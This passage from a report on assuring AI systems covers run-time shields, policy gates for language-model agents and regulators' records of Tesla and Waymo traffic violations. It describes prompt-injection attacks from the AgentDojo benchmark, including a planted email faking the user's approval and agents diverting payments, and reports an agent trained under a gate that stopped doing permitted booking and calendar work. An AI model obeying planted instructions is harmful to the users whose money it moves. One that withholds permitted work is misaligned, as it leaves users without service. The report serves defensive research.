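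The FAA treats run-time assurance as an incomplete solution for learned systems. Its report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk. It concludes that certification still needs significant advances, and recommends new standards for AI and more research on real-time monitoring.

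### Computing a shield from a rule

In reinforcement learning, a monitor that restricts the policy's actions is called a shield. Bloem and colleagues showed in 2015 how a program can derive one from a rule in temporal logic, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learned policies in 2018. The program also needs a model of where each action can lead.

Take a boat on a river three cells wide that flows east. Each second the current carries the boat one column east, and the policy steers north, straight or south. In column 4 there is a dock in row A, where the boat stops, and a weir in rows B and C. The rule is "always (not at the weir)". The program works backwards:

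1. It marks the forbidden cells, B4 and C4, as lost.
2. It marks any cell from which every move leads to a lost cell. This adds C3, because the boat can reach only B4 or C4 from there.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more. C2 survives, because steering north leads to B3.
4. In every remaining cell, it permits only the moves that avoid lost cells.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
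|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A (north) | straight, south | straight, south | straight | dock |
| Row B | north, straight, south | north, straight | north | weir |
| Row C (south) | north, straight | north | none (lost) | weir |

If the policy selects south from B2, the shield overrides it. A monitor that checked only the next position would allow the move because the rule does not forbid C3, but once the boat was there, no later action could save it.

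When a rule depends on earlier actions, the program first converts the formula into a small state machine that records the relevant ones. Suppose a second rule forbids steering north twice in a row. The program now tracks the boat's cell and its last move, and C2 becomes lost because the only way to the dock from there is to steer north twice. The shield therefore also forbids steering south from B1 or straight from C1.

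The guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one, but only if the model of the river is right. If a gust could push the boat one row further south on any move, every cell in column 3 could lead to the weir, and the program would find no safe starting point. The program must also work through every state, which is easy for 12 cells but impossible for camera images. Engineers can write simpler shields by hand, such as the rule that blocked a second reversal in VerticalCAS. A Safety Net also overrides a network, but only to restore the old table's answer.

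### Gates for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send money" with labelled fields for the recipient and amount. A gate can check each call before it runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into such a gate. A language model proposes rules for each sentence of the policy, choosing conditions from a fixed list, and a conventional program repairs or rejects defective rules. The gate itself runs without a language model.

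Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, uses these gates both to restrain agents and to train them. Each rule has an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it enforces. A "forbidden" rule blocks the listed tools when its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them unless it holds. These are the rules for a banking assistant:

| Type | Tools | Condition |
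|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Change password | The new password appears in none of the user's messages |
| Forbidden | Send or schedule a payment | The user has not named the recipient, who is also absent from the account history |
| Precondition | Payments and changes to account details | The user has asked for a change, or the recipient of the payment is known |

The gate takes its facts only from the user's messages and tool results, and keeps the two separate. If an email contains the words "the account holder has approved this transfer", the gate does not count them as the user's approval.

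Yu tested the gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent, a small model, Qwen3-8B, first attempted training tasks. Yu then trained it to prefer its successful, compliant runs over runs that broke a rule, cutting off each bad run just after the first forbidden call. The table gives results from one training run, measured on new tasks under attack.

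| Agent | Gate | Tasks completed | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | 35.5% | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Original | on | 32.2% | 39.2% (blocked) | 0% |
| Trained | off | 40.0% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained | on | 36.0% | 8.8% (blocked) | 0% |

With the gate in place, no attacks succeeded, and the system completed slightly fewer tasks. But Yu counted violations using the gate's own rules, so the figures can't be used to detect a rule that misstates the policy.

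Yu and colleagues checked customer-service agents more independently, measuring violations with a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand. With the gate on, the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiled rules had left out.

### When the compiled rule differs from the policy

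Many of the rules the language model proposed would have been useless or harmful. The checking program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the shop because they could not work as written. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The proposed rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

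Other errors pass checks that cover only a rule's structure. A telephone company's policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

Some discrepancies survived into the gates that Yu used for training:

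- A rule about creating calendar events checks only whether the user has asked for some change, not for that event. It looks for words such as "schedule" and "set" but not "add", so it refused a user who asked the assistant to "add an event". In another test, it let an attacker's event through.
- A rule about deleting email has the same weakness, because a request for any change can satisfy it.
- A rule about sending email checks the links in the message, although its clause concerns the recipient.

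All three rules run exactly as written, every time. An auditor who checked only that the gate enforced its rules would find no fault.

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) checks plans that language models draft for security analysts after a cyberattack. Its verifier can remove forbidden actions and insert required ones. On 200 real incidents, it removed 466 actions that lacked the necessary approval, and the plans still covered as many of the analysts' own actions as before. Giving the models the policy was no substitute for the verifier, since it made one model's plans much less compliant and changed the other's only slightly.

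*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets the rules change after release. A language model proposes edits in response to mistakes, and a conventional program rejects any edit that makes two rules give opposite answers for the same event. A new rule takes effect only after enough cases support it. But the rules test labelled fields that another language model produces from free text. If that model labels a confidential file "public", a rule against sharing confidential files will not apply.

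### The limits of monitors

If monitors and gates check every action and classify it correctly, they can guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect. Wrong inputs break that guarantee, so Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor confirm its inputs and be as independent of the learned function as possible. Independence is hard when the rule concerns something only a camera can detect. A monitor that makes a car give way to pedestrians has to detect the pedestrians, probably with another network, and the auditor then has to assess that network instead.

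Rules that require action are harder to enforce than rules that forbid it. A gate can block a refund but cannot make an agent offer one. In one of Yu's experiments, training on airline tasks produced an agent that changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. It broke no rule about changes, and it completed 31.7% of its tasks because some required no change. SOCpilot's verifier can add missing steps, but none of the 200 incidents triggered its rules for doing so, which Barbieri and colleagues tested only on separate examples.

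A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on when it rejects a decision. Refusing a payment usually does little harm, and a cargo drone over empty land can end its flight. The runway system that Paul and colleagues imagined has no such option. They rate the loss of steering after touchdown as catastrophic, just like wrong steering. If the input filters reject the pictures from all three cameras, the aircraft has no guidance at all. A monitor there would need a second way of finding the centreline, assured to DAL A, and a manufacturer that had one might not need the network.

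Needless interventions can make a system useless. Some users ask an agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file. An attacker's instruction also arrives in a file, so a gate that relies only on the user's words and the account history must block both. Yu and colleagues report that when ordinary tasks resemble attacks in this way, their gate lowered task completion by up to 76 percentage points even with no attack. In aviation, Brat and Pai accept more false alarms as the danger increases, but each false alarm switches control to a fallback that may perform worse.

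A policy could also come to rely on its monitor. If the boat's shield always overrules a turn towards C3 during training, the policy never reaches the weir and may never learn to avoid it. Removing the shield later would then be dangerous. Developers can reduce this risk by penalising each attempt that the shield blocks. Yu's trained agent showed no sign of reliance, since it attempted forbidden calls about equally often with the gate on and off, but its training examples came from runs without the gate. On travel tasks, however, the agent stopped creating calendar events, and its completion rate on tasks that needed a change fell from 64.3% to zero.

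### When an auditor may ignore the policy

An auditor can imagine replacing the network with a program that always picks the worst action available. If the argument for safety still holds, the network's training and internal workings do not matter for that rule. The boat passes this test if the model of the river is correct and every command goes through the shield. The banking gate passes for its rule about unknown recipients, but the worst program could still send the customer's savings to the electricity company, because the company is already in the account history. Yu and colleagues found that the banking assistant diverted a payment to a known recipient in 8 of 288 attacks.

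Even where the test succeeds, the auditor may need to know how often the network triggers the fallback. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. If the network triggers it once in 100,000 hours, the two together fail once in a billion hours, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. If the network triggers it every 100 hours, they fail once in a million hours. Ruling out more than one trigger in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a trigger, which is far more practical than the 3 billion hours needed without a monitor.

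This supports Brat and Pai's position that a learned function must still be assured when run-time assurance is used. They note F3269's warning against using the method as "a substitute for poor complex function design". However, the standard is more permissive than their recommendations because it allows functions that have not gone through the usual development process.

For some rules, an auditor still has to test the policy itself because monitoring individual decisions is not enough. A monitor can check that a lender sends a notice with each refusal, but it cannot detect from a single refusal whether the applicant's race caused it. To find that out, the auditor has to change the details of applications and see how the model responds.

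## Records from systems in use

Once a system is in service, a regulator can compare what it did with what the law required. Driving has the best public record, because traffic law is explicit, recent driving systems are largely learned, and police and other people see or film many of their mistakes. US regulators depend heavily on such records because manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval.

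### Two faults at Tesla

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and navigates under a driver's supervision. The software let cars roll through some stop signs, which traffic law forbids. Tesla described the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and its conditions amount to this rule:

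```
if the driver has enabled rolling stops
   and every road into the junction has a stop sign
   and every road has a limit of 30 mph or less
   and the car is moving at less than 5.6 mph
   and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists are near
   and visibility is good:
       continue without stopping
```

Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused. It switched the feature off with an update, and an inspector who had the source code could have confirmed the correction by reading the code.

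In its 2024 release notes for version 12 of FSD, Tesla announced that a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD in use. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese repost of a news agency story. The cars allegedly ran red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. By December, NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations.

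The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can end in a recall. It was apparently still unresolved in September 2026, when Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that incidents had continued.

The network could do any of this without a line of code that permits it. It may have failed to detect the signal, responded to the signal for another lane, or learned from drivers who ran the light. Tesla could retrain it or add a conventional check for red lights, but NHTSA would need new tests or road records to find out whether the change had fixed the fault. Even the rolling stop could return, because a network that imitates human drivers can learn it from them without any setting for it.

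### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side, although every US state forbids passing a school bus that is showing these signals.

NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

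The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed the footage from its own buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had recorded Waymo's cars passing stopped buses since the first week of classes in August. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo, citing 19 documented incidents and asking whether the company would suspend service at school times, fix the software and file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles but declined to suspend service.

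Waymo explained the cause of the trouble at school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These had caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most cars in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

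Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritised getting out of a vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. The update also improved their behaviour around school buses in other ways.

The violations continued after Waymo announced the fix in a letter of 5 November. On 20 November, Austin's lawyers complained of five since the letter. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain the later violations. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported one on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time the district had counted 24 in all. In early December, the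 district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that "another two or three violations" followed the test.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

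On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

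### Correcting a violation with several causes

The November update probably removed one of several causes of the violation. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had found, although Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by then. The company also dated the first known case to 22 September, about a month after Austin's earliest footage. A regulator that checked only whether Waymo had corrected the stated fault could have closed the case while cars were still passing buses.

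Little is publicly known about how the parts of the system fit together. In December 2025 Waymo described a large learned model that interprets the scene, predicts what others will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate layer that checks those paths. The recall report does not specify whether the features for priority vehicles were code, part of the learned model or a mixture, so an outsider can't tell whether the correction changed code or weights.

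The fault arose when Waymo changed its predictions of other road users and a feature that used those predictions began to misfire. This can happen in conventional software too, but if the predictor is a network, the developer has to retest every rule that depends on its output, including rules that nobody meant to affect.

A problem with closed roads also recurred. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might enter closed motorway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had finished an update for the hand signals but was still working on one for the closed lanes.

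### Counts without rates

The update may have reduced school bus incidents even though NHTSA found that most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed 20 buses in the two months before the update and 30 in the six school months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the monthly number halved. If the fleet had also doubled, the rate per car would have fallen by three-quarters. The public cannot do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA has treated its total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that examined the filing.

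Austin has better data than most places because the cameras on all 519 of its buses film both Waymo's cars and human drivers. They record more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. In the January incident, five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. But nobody has published how many stopped buses either group encountered, so neither has a known violation rate.

The district's police prefer to compare Waymo with people who got a ticket in the first term, about 98% of whom did not get a second. This is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But it does point to a difference in how correction works, since a ticket warns one driver, while a fault in shared software stays in every car until the company finds and removes it.

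Violations that cause no harm often go unrecorded. NHTSA started to look at school buses because of one video. In October 2026 it began to consider a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Publicity raises the count, because people look harder once they have heard of a problem.

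Crashes are more likely to reach a regulator, but the first account of one can be wrong. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident in 2026, the driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver-assistance system had been in use (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). A database that recorded only whether the system was on would have counted this crash against the system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in federal records in which one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged, but redactions limit what readers can learn about the causes.

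Software updates make the records harder still to interpret. Nobody outside Waymo could have seen that the August release had changed how its cars treated buses, and Tesla updated its software in the same week that NHTSA announced its investigation. A year of incidents may therefore come from several policies. To compare them, an auditor needs the software version for each incident and the distance driven on each version.

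### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls were concentrated among devices with little or no reported clinical validation.

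The link with validation is plausible, because a trial in ordinary clinics can reveal faults that do not appear in laboratory data, as the IDx-DR trial did. But the study cannot show that missing trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units or make more complicated products. A recall of an AI-enabled scanner may also concern a conventional part. The 43% figure should be interpreted cautiously too, because many of the devices were new, and one authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the end of the study.

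Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues found in 2025 that 823 AI-enabled devices had produced only 943 reports to the FDA by 2023, nearly all of them about fewer than five products. The other devices are unlikely to have all worked almost perfectly. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may never learn that it was visible on the scan, and so have nothing to report.

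In February 2026 Reuters reported on TruDi, a system that guides instruments during sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase justifies an investigation, but the reports are unconfirmed, the second period is longer, and the number of operations in each period is unknown. The company that now owns TruDi disputes that the AI caused any injury.

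### What companies must record and report

| System | Required record or report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars and driver assistance in the US | Serious crashes, within five days, if the system was on in the 30 seconds before impact | Violations without a crash |
| Driverless cars in California, since July 2026 | Police notices that a car broke a traffic law | Violations that no officer sees |
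| Lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation 157 | Times stored in the car for events such as activation, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | The surroundings, which determine whether most manoeuvres were lawful |
| Medical devices in the US | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Wrong results that nobody recognises as wrong |

The reporting rule in the first row worked as intended in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA (2026)). It had no such duty when its cars passed school buses without hitting anyone. For medical devices, the reporting rules matter more once a manufacturer has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), because the FDA might not review each new version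 before patients encounter it.

The United Nations has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A working party approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. Such regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so this one cannot apply before the end of 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer must pass an audit of how it manages safety, present a structured argument that the system is safe, and support that argument with tests. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities, whether or not there has been a crash. The value of these reports will depend on which events the manufacturer counts as safety problems.

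### Crash rates and single violations

Waymo answers criticism about school buses by pointing to its overall record. It told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, suspending service at school times could put children in more danger, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The claim can at least be measured, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, far more than the minimum Kalra and Paddock give for assessing rates of reported injuries.

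An overall crash rate is almost no help in judging how safely a fleet drives around school buses. According to NHTSA, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States between 2014 and 2023, fewer than four a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so there is roughly one such death per 800 billion miles. At two million miles a week, a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would take about 8,000 years to cause one. A fleet that ignored every stop arm could be many times more dangerous to these children and still have an excellent crash record.

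Texas law also makes no exception for drivers with good records. Waymo's safety record is relevant to whether it should have to suspend service while it repairs the software, but not to whether its cars broke the law. Waymo's own safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Tesla also had to remove its rolling-stop feature, although there were no known crashes and the feature operated only when the junction looked clear.

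In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways on the basis of violations alone, after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything in the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

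A regulator that demanded no violations at all could never approve a car on the evidence of tests, because a test without violations only puts an upper limit on the violation rate. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows some risk, defining "legally" as driving with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". It treats driving safely as a separate requirement, so a good crash record cannot make up for a poor legal one. The Act does not specify how low the risk of an infraction must be. A single limit for all infractions would allow a similar trade-off, since a car that never speeds could make up for illegally passing school buses.
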